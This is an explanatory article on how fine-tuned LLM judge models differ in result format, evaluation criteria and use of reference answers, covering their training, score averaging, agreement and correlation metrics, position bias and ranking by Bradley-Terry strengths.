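# How fine-tuned LLM judges differ: result format, evaluation criteria and reference answers

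## What a fine-tuned judge is and the three choices behind it

A fine-tuned judge, or judge model, is a language model trained to evaluate what other models write. It takes a request and one or more answers, and returns a verdict, usually with a written explanation called a critique. Developers use judges to compare models and, during training, to give a model feedback on which of its answers were better.

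Judge models differ in three design choices. The result format may be a score, a choice between two answers, or a list of errors. The evaluation criteria may be the same for every case, implicit in the training examples, or included in the input. Some judges need a reference answer, which is a supplied example of a correct or excellent response, while others work without one.

To illustrate these choices, suppose a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was completed and how tall it is. Answer A reads, "1889. It is 330 metres tall." Answer B reads, "What a lovely question! Workers finished the Eiffel Tower, the pride of Paris, in 1899, and it stands 330 metres high. Go at sunset if you can!" The reference answer gives 1889 and 330 metres. Answer A is short and correct, while Answer B is longer and friendlier but gives a completion date ten years too late.

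### Why researchers began to train judges

Automatic evaluation of text used to rely heavily on metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer. These metrics are unreliable on free-form text. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) gives an example in which the right answer to a question about a band's albums is "4". ROUGE-1 gives it zero because the reference spells out "four", while an unfinished sentence that never reaches a number gets 0.30.

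By 2023 the common remedy was to send the request, the answer and some instructions to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and ask for a grade. A general-purpose model used this way without special training is a prompted judge. The use of LLM judges of all kinds has kept growing. In the conference papers that Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed, LLM judges appeared more often than human evaluation in 2025.

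GPT-4 had drawbacks as a judge for large-scale evaluation. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) estimated that using it to compare four kinds of model in four sizes on 1,000 test cases would cost more than $2,000. They also objected that OpenAI could update the model at any time, so a researcher who repeated an experiment later might be using a different judge. Relying on GPT-4 left a for-profit company in control of the judge. In *PandaLM*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) raised privacy as another concern, because using a judge behind a company's interface means sending test data to that company, which running a judge on one's own machines avoids.

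An open model that judged well enough would have met all these objections without fine-tuning. But in their first trials, Kim and colleagues found that even the largest open model, with 70 billion parameters, could not match proprietary models at applying a custom rubric, a structured description of what each score means. So they and others trained smaller open models for evaluation. The resulting models were cheap to run. The smallest JudgeLM, with 7 billion parameters, judges 5,000 pairs of answers in three minutes on eight A100 graphics processors.

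The argument has since shifted towards specialisation. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, want judges that check single steps of an automated agent's work, where the delay and price of every call matter. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model separately on each of six yes-or-no criteria. It averaged 90.4 on macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives both labels equal weight, against 78.6 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best prompted judge they tried. Part of that lead arose because the small model had trained on hundreds of examples from the same datasets as the test, while the prompted judges had seen only the instructions. Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT 5.6 both beat it on one criterion, whether a tool call has the right parameters.

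### How a judge differs from a prompted judge and from a reward model

A prompted judge and a judge model can receive the same text and return the same kind of output. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for NLG Evaluation*, distinguish the judge model by its weights, which have been trained for evaluation. The user of a prompted judge can change the criteria or the result format by rewriting the prompt. A judge model has been trained on many thousands of examples of one task or a few, and may do badly on others. For instance, Zhu and colleagues found that judges trained without reference answers performed poorly with them, and judges trained with reference answers performed poorly without them. A design change that takes one line in a prompt can therefore require retraining a judge model.

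A scalar reward model is a closer relative. It too learns to evaluate answers, but it returns only a number. As Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, describe the usual construction, developers attach a small, untrained output layer to a language model, so that the whole maps a request q and an answer a to a score r(q, a). They then train it on pairs in which people have marked a winner a⁺ and a loser a⁻. The Bradley-Terry model turns the two scores into a probability that the winner wins:

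P(a⁺ beats a⁻) = σ(r(q, a⁺) − r(q, a⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training raises this probability across the dataset. If the finished model gives Answer A a score of 2.0 and Answer B a score of 0.5, the difference of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.82 that A is better, but the scores contain no information about the date.

A judge model would describe the date problem in a written critique. Ye and colleagues tested whether writing critiques reduces accuracy by training a scalar reward model and a judge from the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same human preferences. In creative writing, the judge picked the preferred answer in 72.4% of cases, against 69.4% for the reward model. The differences in mathematics (85.0% against 84.8%) and code (70.1% against 69.4%) were too small to be statistically significant.

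Researchers don't always follow this distinction. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts judges as "generative" reward models, because a program can extract a score from their text and use it in training like any other reward.

### How to make a judge

The standard recipe has four steps, and JudgeLM follows it closely.

Zhu and colleagues sampled 105,000 requests from public instruction datasets and collected answers from 11 open models. They added the reference answer to each set of answers and drew pairs from it at random. Kim and colleagues instead started with rubrics and had GPT-4 write requests to suit them. For each request, GPT-4 then wrote five answers, one meant to earn each score from 1 to 5. Their dataset has 20,000 answers at each score, which keeps the judge from learning to favour a common score. The drawback is that all the answers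 are GPT-4's imitations of good and bad work.

Each case also needs a verdict for the judge to learn from. In most projects, it comes from a teacher model, a stronger model whose evaluations the judge learns to imitate. JudgeLM's teacher was GPT-4, which scored both answers in a pair and gave reasons, once with the reference answer and once without. For the Eiffel Tower pair, it might return scores of 10 and 4, with a sentence about the wrong year. Wang and colleagues used the cheaper GPT-3.5, which had position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because of its position in the input. They removed every case in which its verdict changed when the answers were swapped, and kept 300,000.

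Verdicts can also come from people. In *LLM-based NLG Evaluation*, a survey of automatic evaluation, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) say that human verdicts may be better, but few projects can afford enough of them to train a model adequately. Verdicts from a teacher model are easier to get in large numbers, but they may be worse and may pass on the teacher's biases. A judge can still outperform its teacher. On a test set with human labels, GPT-3.5 was right in 63% of cases. The 7-billion-parameter PandaLM trained on its verdicts was right in 59%, and the 70-billion-parameter version in 67%, about level with GPT-4. Wang and colleagues credit much of that performance to the filtering of the training data.

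Developers put every case into a fixed input template, with the same instructions and the same order of parts. JudgeLM has one template for cases with a reference answer and another for cases without. Prometheus writes its critique before its score so that the score can draw on the reasoning. Kim and colleagues found that the output degenerated without a fixed marker phrase between the two. JudgeLM gives its scores first, so users can save time by stopping the output before the reasons.

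**Fine-tuning.** The last step is ordinary supervised training. For an input x and the teacher's output y, a sequence of word fragments y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to each successive token of the teacher's text. The verdict is part of that text, so it needs no separate training mechanism. Wang and colleagues trained PandaLM for two passes over its data on eight GPUs.

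Later projects have added two other kinds of training. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, explain the difference by how each uses the correct label:

- Supervised fine-tuning keeps the sampled critiques that end in the right verdict and trains the judge to imitate them.
- Preference training, most often by a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), also uses the critiques that end in the wrong verdict. It trains the judge to make the right one more probable relative to the wrong one.
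- Reinforcement learning needs no critiques from a teacher. The judge writes its own, and a program checks only the verdict. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of biomedical judges, the reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not.

Zangooei and colleagues tabulate the training of 14 open judges from 2023 to 2026. The five general-purpose judges listed first all used plain supervised fine-tuning, and four of the other nine used reinforcement learning.

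### The judge as a function

Whatever its training, a judge can be written as a function:

J(q, A, c, r) = (k, v)

Here q is the request and A is the answer or answers. The criteria c and the reference answer r are optional. The judge returns a critique k and a verdict v. This notation combines two narrower ones. Singh and colleagues map a question and two responses to an optional explanation and a verdict. Li, Xu and colleagues allow for a reference but have no separate input for criteria.

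The result format determines what v can be. In scoring, A contains one answer and v is a point on a fixed scale. A judge might give Answer A a 5 and, in a separate run, give Answer B a 2. In pairwise comparison, A contains both answers and v indicates which is better, though some designs also allow a tie. In error analysis, v is a list of errors, usually with the location, type and severity of each. Answer A would get an empty list, and Answer B would get one entry with "1899" as the location, "wrong date" as the type and "serious" as the severity.

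The other two choices concern the criteria c and the reference answer r. Explicit criteria are written in the input for each case, and changing them can reverse the verdict. The judge should prefer Answer A if the criterion is "factual accuracy" and Answer B if it is "warmth towards the reader". If c is empty, the judge still applies some standard, which may be one set of criteria for every case (fixed criteria) or something it learned from its training examples that appears nowhere in the input (implicit criteria). A judge that has the reference answer can check 1899 against 1889, while a judge without it must have learned the date in training.

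### How researchers measure a judge

Researchers test a judge by measuring agreement, the share of cases in which its verdict matches a label they take as correct. Agreement suits pairwise comparison, where a verdict is either right or wrong, but the figure means little without a baseline. Wang and colleagues trained one version of PandaLM on verdicts without reasons or reference answers, and it matched the human labels in 47.25% of cases, against 59.26% for the full version. The second answer wins in 472 of their 999 test cases, so by this measure the version without reasons did no better than a judge that always chose the second answer.

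The source of the labels matters as much. Zhu and colleagues report agreement above 90% for JudgeLM and compare it with 82%, the highest agreement between people on another test, MT-bench. But JudgeLM's figure measures agreement with GPT-4, which produced its training labels, so it shows how well JudgeLM imitates GPT-4, not how often people would agree with JudgeLM.

Exact agreement is too coarse a measure for scores. If a person gives a 5, a judge that gives a 4 is closer than one that gives a 1, but exact agreement counts both as equally wrong. Researchers therefore use correlation coefficients, which run from −1 to 1. Kim and colleagues report three such coefficients.

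Pearson's r measures how closely the judge's scores x and the human scores y follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the two averages. Spearman's ρ is the same formula with ranks in place of scores, so only the order of the answers counts. Kendall's τ takes the answers two at a time. With C pairs that judge and human put in the same order, D pairs that they put in opposite order, and n answers in all,

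τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

Ties are frequent on a five-point scale, and a common variant, τ-b, corrects the denominator for them.

Suppose people score five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge gives them 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4. Pearson and Spearman are both 0.9, but Kendall is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8 because one of the ten pairs is in the wrong order. A constant error doesn't lower any of the three coefficients. If people score four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, all three correlations are 1, even though the judge and the people agree on none of the scores. Such a judge would rank models correctly but couldn't reliably enforce a pass mark, because it scores every answer one point too high.

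### Eight judges, classified

Gao and colleagues classified eight early judge models by the three design choices, as shown in the table below. The table uses "fixed" for their label "unified" and "error analysis" for their label "MQM" (Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a scheme for marking errors in translations).

| Judge | Result format | Criteria | Needs a reference answer? | Source and number of training verdicts |
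|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | Pairwise comparison | Fixed | No | GPT-3.5, 300,000 |
| Prometheus | Scoring | Explicit | Yes | GPT-4, 100,000 |
| Shepherd | Overall judgement in words | Fixed | No | People, 1,317 |
| TIGERScore | Error analysis | Implicit | No | GPT-4, 48,000 |
| InstructScore | Error analysis | Implicit | Yes | GPT-4, 40,000 |
| Auto-J | Scoring and pairwise comparison | Implicit | No | GPT-4, 4,396 |
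| CritiqueLLM | Scoring | Fixed | Optional | GPT-4, 9,332 |
| JudgeLM | Scoring and pairwise comparison | Fixed | Optional | GPT-4, 100,000 |

Some of the labels are debatable. The survey's table puts PandaLM under fixed criteria, but its text lists the model with TIGERScore and Auto-J among the judges with implicit criteria. Both labels are defensible, because Wang and colleagues steered GPT-3.5 towards the same qualities throughout, such as clarity and conciseness, but the input they describe for PandaLM contains only the request and the two answers. Shepherd doesn't fit neatly into any of the three result formats because it points out errors and suggests improvements in free text.

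Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) published a revised version of the survey in the journal *Computational Linguistics*. It keeps the labels of all eight original judges, including the inconsistency over PandaLM, and adds four newer models. Prometheus 2 does both scoring and pairwise comparison, uses explicit criteria and requires a reference answer. Themis gives scores, and CompassJudger-1 does both tasks. Both use explicit criteria and need no reference, though CompassJudger-1 can also run without criteria. Self-Taught compares pairs under fixed criteria, also without a reference. Three of the four new models take their criteria from the input, compared with only one of the original eight.

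## Judges that give a score

A scoring judge has no second answer to compare with. It uses its instructions, its training and, if it has one, a rubric to decide whether an answer deserves a 3 or a 4.

### From answer to number

Take Answer B, the friendly reply that dates the Eiffel Tower to 1899. A judge that writes its critique first would handle it in four steps:

1. The judge reads the filled-in template as a single text.
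2. The judge writes its critique one token (word fragment) at a time: "The height is right, but the completion date is 1889, not 1899."
3. It writes a fixed phrase that introduces the score. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, use "So the overall score is".
4. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program takes the most probable number, or draws one at random according to the probabilities.

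When a judge writes its critique before its score, the score s depends on both the input x and the critique k, with probability p(s | x, k). A judge that gives its score first uses p(s | x). It has to catch the wrong date while reading the input, and its critique then explains a score that it can no longer change.

Writing the critique first lets the judge reason before it scores, but it also makes the score depend on one critique. Suppose half of the judge's possible critiques of Answer B point out the wrong date and lead to a 2, while the other half miss it and lead to a 4. A single run then returns either a confident 2 or a confident 4. A judge that scores before writing anything can divide its probability between the two.

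### Two ways to read the score

The usual method is to take the number that the judge emits. The alternative is to average over all the scores, weighting each by its probability:

E[s] = Σ s · p(s)

Suppose a judge gives one answer probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for scores of 3, 4 and 5, and gives another answer 0.35, 0.5 and 0.15. The most probable score is 4 both times, so the emitted scores are tied. The averages are

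- 3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.3 = 4.1
- 3 × 0.35 + 4 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.15 = 3.8

and the first answer comes out ahead. Chiang and colleagues give the statistical reason for preferring the average. The emitted score is the best guess if only an exact match counts, but the average has the smallest expected squared error. It does assume that the step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as the step from 4 to 5.

For the average to be correct, the probabilities of the allowed scores must add up to 1. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that an earlier method, G-Eval, does not ensure this. If other words took 10% of the probability in the first example, the sum would fall from 4.1 to 3.69 even though the answer's quality was the same. The program must also pick out the score from any other numbers in the output, since a critique of Answer B may contain 1889, 1899 and 330 before the score.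 *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of judges that handle images as well as text, first searches for the label "Score:" and, if it is missing, uses the last valid digit in the output.

The method doesn't work with some commercial models because they don't return token probabilities. Others return only some of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, returned probabilities for only the 20 most probable tokens, so *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* assigns a tiny fixed probability to any score missing from that list. Anyone who runs an open judge model on their own machines can get all the probabilities.

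### What averaging gains

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the two readings on three general-purpose models and one trained judge, Prometheus 2. Their larger test set, RewardBench, has 2,985 requests, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Each judge scored the two answers separately from 1 to 9, and earned one point if the preferred answer scored higher and half a point for a tie. They ran every judge both with a critique before the score and with no critique.

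| Judge | Critique first, emitted score | Critique first, averaged score | No critique, emitted score | No critique, averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

The average is more accurate in every row, and by a much larger margin when there is no critique. It was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases across all the settings tested, including some where the judge saw both answers together.

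Ties account for nearly all of the gain. Without a critique, GPT-4o gave equal scores to 17% of the pairs, and the average was higher for the right answer in 72% of those pairs. Raising accuracy from 50% to 72% on 17% of the cases adds 3.7 points of the total 4.0-point gain. The same calculation for Llama-3.1-8B, which tied on 35% of pairs, gives 6.7 of 7.1 points.

Using a finer scale instead did not reliably improve the emitted score. On a 99-point scale, Llama's ties fell to 24%, while GPT-4o's rose to 20%. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tried five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, on 30 combinations of model and dataset, and each range performed best at least once. Averaging beat the emitted score in most of their runs too.

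An average still discards information. A judge that puts all its probability on 3 and a judge that splits it equally between 1 and 5 both return 3.0. Liu and colleagues therefore combined the full score distributions of six small judges before averaging. With equal weights, the combined score had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.304 with human labels, lower than the 0.341 from picking the best single judge for each test. A small network that set new weights for every answer raised the correlation to 0.383. The network's improvement over the best single judge became statistically significant only after they added more test sets.

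### Whether the critique should come first

The table suggests that critiques hurt performance. Wang, Zhang and Choi attribute this to critiques narrowing the judge's score distribution. With scores rescaled to 0–1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution on RewardBench was 0.103 without a critique and 0.039 after one. Once the critique has fixed one line of reasoning, averaging over the distribution adds little. However, the three researchers tested only one critique prompt per setting and did not train any of the models themselves.

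Chiang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the data that Kim and colleagues had built for Prometheus, and measured Pearson's r on four test sets. With ordinary training and the score taken as the judge wrote it, the judge that wrote critiques averaged 0.557 and the judge that gave only a number averaged 0.488. Most of that lead came from MT-Bench, and the number-only judge was slightly ahead on Prometheus's own test set.

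They then changed the training loss. The ordinary loss ignores the distance between scores. If the correct score is 1, a judge that puts 0.6 on 1 and 0.4 on 2 incurs the same loss as a judge that puts 0.6 on 1 and 0.4 on 5. Chiang and colleagues added the squared error of the averaged score:

(s* − Σ s · p(s))²

where s* is the correct score. The two judges have averages of 1.4 and 2.6, so this term is 0.16 for the first and 2.56 for the second. A number-only judge trained on squared error reached 0.623, well above the ordinary judge with critiques. Adding critiques to the new method gave 0.650, but only if the judge trained on critiques in its own style. With GPT-4's critiques it reached just 0.556.

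A judge can learn to rely on critiques that are better than its own. After training on GPT-4's critiques, the model was typically off by 0.12 points on the training cases when it read GPT-4's critique and by 0.63 when it read its own. Chiang and colleagues therefore had this first model write new critiques, attached the correct scores to them, and trained a fresh copy of Mistral on the result, which eliminated the gap.

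How they read the score mattered even without the new loss. One of their judges, trained in the ordinary way on such self-written critiques, scored 0.521 when they used the numbers it output and 0.617 when they used its averages.

Two other studies support putting the score first. *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025), a study of a fine-tuned essay scorer, found that scores varied less and explanations were better when the score came before the explanation. The models in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) predict people's choices and are not judges, but moving the decision ahead of the reasoning raised their result from 0.649 to 0.736. For a small judge, then, writing a critique does not automatically improve accuracy, and its more certain benefit is that a person can read it.

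### Themis, a scoring judge trained on human ratings

Most early judges were trained only on GPT-4's verdicts. For *Themis*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2024) started from human ratings and used GPT-4 to check them. They gathered 58 datasets of human ratings, with about 500,000 rated texts across nine tasks, including summarisation, dialogue and story generation. More than half of the texts come from machine translation. Many datasets named a quality such as "coherence" without defining it, so the researchers wrote the missing definitions by hand.

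GPT-4 then evaluated every text ten times, writing an analysis before each rating. Three filters picked out the more reliable cases:

- **Agreement with itself.** If seven of GPT-4's ten ratings are 2, then 2 is the "consistent rating" and the self-consistency is 0.7. Hu and colleagues preferred texts with high self-consistency and kept only the evaluations that gave the consistent rating.
- **Agreement with people.** They preferred texts whose consistent rating was close to the human one.
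- **Agreement between analysis and rating.** GPT-4 reread its evaluations to check that each analysis supported its rating and dealt with the right quality.

Balancing the selection across tasks, qualities and ratings left 67,180 training cases. No case included a reference answer, because many of the datasets had none or only poor, automatically built ones.

After supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B came preference training on 10,000 pairs of evaluations. In each pair, the chosen evaluation gives the consistent rating and the rejected one gives a different rating. Hu and colleagues modified the standard DPO loss so that the size of the disagreement counts:

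loss = −log σ(d − α · |R_chosen − R_rejected|)

Here d measures how far training has shifted the judge towards the chosen evaluation and away from the rejected one, R is each evaluation's rating, and α is 1. Ordinary DPO uses only d. If d is 2 and the ratings are 2 and 3, the loss is −log σ(1) = 0.31. If the ratings are 2 and 5, the loss is −log σ(−1) = 1.31, so the larger rating error gets a stronger correction.

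On six test datasets left out of training, Themis had an average Spearman correlation of 0.542 with human ratings, compared with 0.521 for GPT-4, 0.319 for TIGERScore and 0.246 for Auto-J. GPT-4 did better than Themis on dialogue and translation. TIGERScore and Auto-J cannot rate a specific quality, so their overall score was used for each one, which put them at a disadvantage. Themis also beat judges that were given a reference answer, including the original Prometheus, which reached 0.163 on summaries compared with 0.553 for Themis.

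The test datasets covered much the same tasks as the training data, which favoured Themis. On two tasks missing from that data, instruction following and long-form question answering, Themis still scored higher than GPT-4 (0.545 to 0.442).

Further experiments show where the performance came from. Training on 67,000 unfiltered cases gave 0.476, and training on the whole unfiltered collection gave 0.493. Filtered data without preference training gave 0.508, and ordinary DPO raised that to 0.528. The choice of starting model mattered about as much as the filtering, since the full method reached only 0.478 when applied to Llama-2-7B.

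Hu and colleagues tested Themis using a single output score for each text. They rejected averaging scores over repeated runs because it takes more computation, is unstable, and loses the written analysis.

### Unstable, inflated and tied scores

A judge can have a good correlation and still rarely tell two answers apart. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges for this problem. Nine were general-purpose models, and three had been trained as judges: Prometheus 2 and two sizes of Selene. The test used 5,000 requests, each with one answer that GPT-4 preferred and one that it rejected. The judges saw one answer at a time, with no reference answer, and wrote a critique before giving a score. Each judge scored every answer ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words, on a 5-point and a 10-point scale.

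Judges often gave the same answer different scores when they rated it repeatedly. For the most consistent judges, including the 70-billion-parameter Selene, 70–80% of the ratings matched the judge's most frequent rating for that answer, compared with 40–50% for Prometheus 2. *Rating Roulette* (2025) also found low consistency across identical runs, though newer and larger models were more consistent.

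The scores were also inflated. On the 10-point scale, some judges, including Selene, gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most answers look good when there is no other answer to compare them with. The high scores leave little room at the top of the scale, so ties are common. On the 5-point scale, the larger Selene scored the preferred answer higher in 50.0% of pairs and tied in 43.8%. Prometheus 2 scored the preferred answer higher in 20.6% of pairs, lower in 19.1% and the same in 60.3%. When it gave two answers different scores, it scored the preferred one higher only about 52% of the time.

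The 10-point scale cut Prometheus 2's ties to 30.7%, but the extra distinctions were wrong as often as they were right. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the 10-point prompt, as printed in the appendix, describes ten levels but specifies "an integer between 1 and 5".

Always taking the most probable token would make the scores repeatable, and averaging many runs would steady them, but neither would make a biased judge accurate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that repetition only "sharpens a biased number". Two models that correlated equally well with human scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Adjusting a judge's scores to match human scores on 30 to 100 essays removed most of the error that such an adjustment can remove.

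### Scores from inside the model

The remedy that Girrbach and colleagues propose is to stop relying on the emitted number. They tested three replacements:

- **Averaged score.** The judge must reply with a bare integer from 0 to 10, and a program averages over the probabilities.
- **Probability of "yes".** The judge must say whether the answer is good, and the score is the probability it gives to "yes".
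- **Probe.** A small classifier reads the model's internal activations at the point where the rating would come. It learns from answers labelled good or bad, while the judge itself stays unchanged.

The table shows how often each method scored the preferred answer higher, averaged over ten test sets. Ties in the emitted scores were broken at random.

| Judge | Emitted 10-point score | Averaged score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
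|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene (70B) | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 79–80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

Averaging helped three of the five judges but made Qwen3 14B worse, so it should be tested on labelled cases before use. It barely improved agreement with ratings on a fixed scale, where Selene's average Pearson correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.64. Averaging helps by separating answers that would otherwise tie. When the task was to rank answers from 22 models to the same request, it raised Selene's rank correlation with GPT-5 mini's ordering from 0.40 to 0.48.

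Only the emitted scores followed a critique, so the comparison with averaged scores changes both the scoring method and the use of a critique. Wang, Zhang and Choi varied these separately, and their results suggest that both changes contribute to the difference.

Prometheus 2 scored zero because it did not follow the instruction to reply with a bare integer. Girrbach and colleagues take this as a sign that training a model to judge can damage its other abilities. But the probe still recovered much of the scoring information from the model, and Wang, Zhang and Choi got usable averages from the same judge by writing the opening words of its reply for it, so that the next token had to be a score.

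## Judges that compare two answers

A comparing judge reads both answers in one input, so it can check 1889 directly against 1899. It only has to decide which answer is better, not how good either one is. PandaLM and JudgeLM make that decision in different ways.

### A named winner or two scores

PandaLM writes a verdict ("1", "2" or "Tie"), a short reason and its own reference answer, in that order. In one training case from Wang and colleagues, the task is to give an example of qualitative data. The first answer is customer feedback and the second is a customer review. The verdict is a tie because both answers are correct and similar, and the reference answer gives an interview transcript as its example.

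PandaLM generates its verdict before its reasons and reference answer, so the accuracy it gains from them seems to come from training on them rather than from generating them.

The first line of JudgeLM's output contains two scores from 1 to 10, such as "10 4" for the Eiffel Tower pair. A program then picks the answer with the higher score as the winner, or declares a tie if the scores are equal. In their template, Zhu and colleagues ask for a rating of helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. Before fine-tuning, Vicuna-13B, one of the base models, failed to return a pair of scores for 77% of the test questions, while JudgeLM always returned one.

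Two scores give the user more information than the name of the winner, since 10 and 4 suggest a clear win and 8 and 7 a narrow one. But a judge that scores each answer separately might give the same answers different numbers, because JudgeLM is given both answers together and its score for one can depend on the other.

### Position bias

Zhu and colleagues give an example in which the order of the answers decided the verdict. The request was to categorise a list of flowers. One answer labelled each flower as a shrub, an annual or a perennial, while the other only repeated the list. An early version of the judge gave 8 to whichever answer came first and 6 to the other. The critique also changed with the order, and described the repeated list as "correctly categorizing the flowers" when that answer came first. A user who saw only one of the critiques would have had little reason to suspect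 that the order had affected the verdict.

The size of the bias varies widely between judges. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four prompted judges on 1,200 pairs each, with no ties allowed. GPT-OSS-120b chose the same position in both orders, reversing its verdict, in 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts in 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama 3 8B.

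Judges also differ in which position they favour. JudgeLM leaned towards the first answer. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's choice depended on the order in 908 cases from a set of summaries. It picked whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. The favoured position can also change with the task. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), GPT-5.4 mini compared school texts for readability and student essays for quality. Among the pairs it judged inconsistently, it favoured the first text 97% of the time on readability and 3% of the time on essays. A correction measured on one task could therefore make the bias worse on another.

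Training a model to judge doesn't remove position bias. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested RRM-7B, a trained judge, on a set of instruction-following pairs. Its accuracy was 75.8% with the answers in one order and 29.6% with the order reversed. These figures add up to 105.4, close to the 100 that a judge looking only at position would produce.

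### Judging in both orders

The simplest remedy is to run the judge twice, swapping the answers the second time. Wang and colleagues do this with PandaLM and record a tie if the two verdicts conflict. This prevents position from deciding the winner, but it produces many ties. People labeled 105 of the 999 test pairs as ties, while the 7-billion-parameter version of PandaLM produced 297. Some of those 297 are genuine ties and others are conflicting verdicts recorded as ties, but the final verdict does not distinguish them.

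Another option is to average the two runs. If J(a, b) is the judge's preference for answer a when a comes first, on a scale from 0 to 1, the corrected preference is

J̃(a, b) = ½ (J(a, b) + 1 − J(b, a))

Suppose a judge prefers Answer A with a strength of 0.9 when A comes first, but prefers B with a strength of 0.6 when B comes first. The corrected preference for A is ½ (0.9 + 1 − 0.6) = 0.65. The judge still favours A, but less strongly than when A came first.

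Researchers who test judges often use a stricter rule. Singh and colleagues count a verdict as correct only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders. Under this "consistent accuracy", a judge that guesses at random gets 25% and one that always picks the first answer gets zero, so a score of 60% isn't comparable to 60% in a single order.

### Training on swapped copies

Zhu and colleagues object that judging twice doubles the time and leaves the bias in the model, so they try to remove the bias in training. They make a copy of each training case with the two answers and their GPT-4 scores swapped. The same answer then wins in both positions, so position no longer helps the model predict the verdict.

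The JudgeLM paper measured the effect on a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on 3,500 cases. Consistency is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the two answers are swapped. The next two columns split the remaining cases by which position the change favoured. The table also includes three other versions of JudgeLM, all trained without swapped copies.

| Version of JudgeLM | Consistency | Favoured first | Favoured second | Agreement with GPT-4 |
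|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 3,500 cases | 73.45% | 19.83% | 6.72% | 75.87% |
| The same, with swapped copies | 78.89% | 15.34% | 5.77% | 76.51% |
| 7B, 3,500 cases, critique before scores | 74.39% | 15.05% | 10.56% | 75.54% |
| 7B, 10,000 cases | 78.25% | 17.30% | 4.45% | 78.89% |
| 33B, 100,000 cases | 87.93% | 6.85% | 5.22% | 90.06% |

Swapped copies raised consistency by 5.44 points but agreement by only 0.64. Agreement can rise less than consistency because a judge that reverses its verdict is already right in one of the two orders. Making it consistent improves its average accuracy only if it settles on the right answer more often than the wrong one. The effect was similar when Zhu and colleagues started from LLaMA instead of Vicuna, with consistency rising from 69.59% to 73.50% and agreement from 71.30% to 72.41%.

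More training data improved consistency about as much as swapping did, and improved agreement more. But each new case needs a verdict from GPT-4, while a swapped copy doesn't need a new one. Writing the critique first mostly changed the direction of the bias. Fewer verdict changes favoured the first answer and more favoured the second, so the total number of changes hardly fell.

Swapping can also be part of reinforcement learning. Rubric-ARM, the judge introduced in the study that tested RRM-7B, was trained with the answers in random order during reward collection, and its results stayed stable when the order changed at test time.

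### From comparisons to a ranking

People who compare many systems usually want a ranking. The Bradley-Terry formula for reward models also works here, with a strength θᵢ for each system i in place of a score for each answer:

P(i beats j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ)

Suppose one system wins 75 of 100 comparisons with another. The lead that best fits this result makes σ(θᵢ − θⱼ) equal to 0.75, so

θᵢ − θⱼ = ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

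The same lead is about 191 points on the Elo scale, which chess players and many model leaderboards use. Only differences between strengths matter, so an analyst can set one system's strength to zero and measure the others relative to it.

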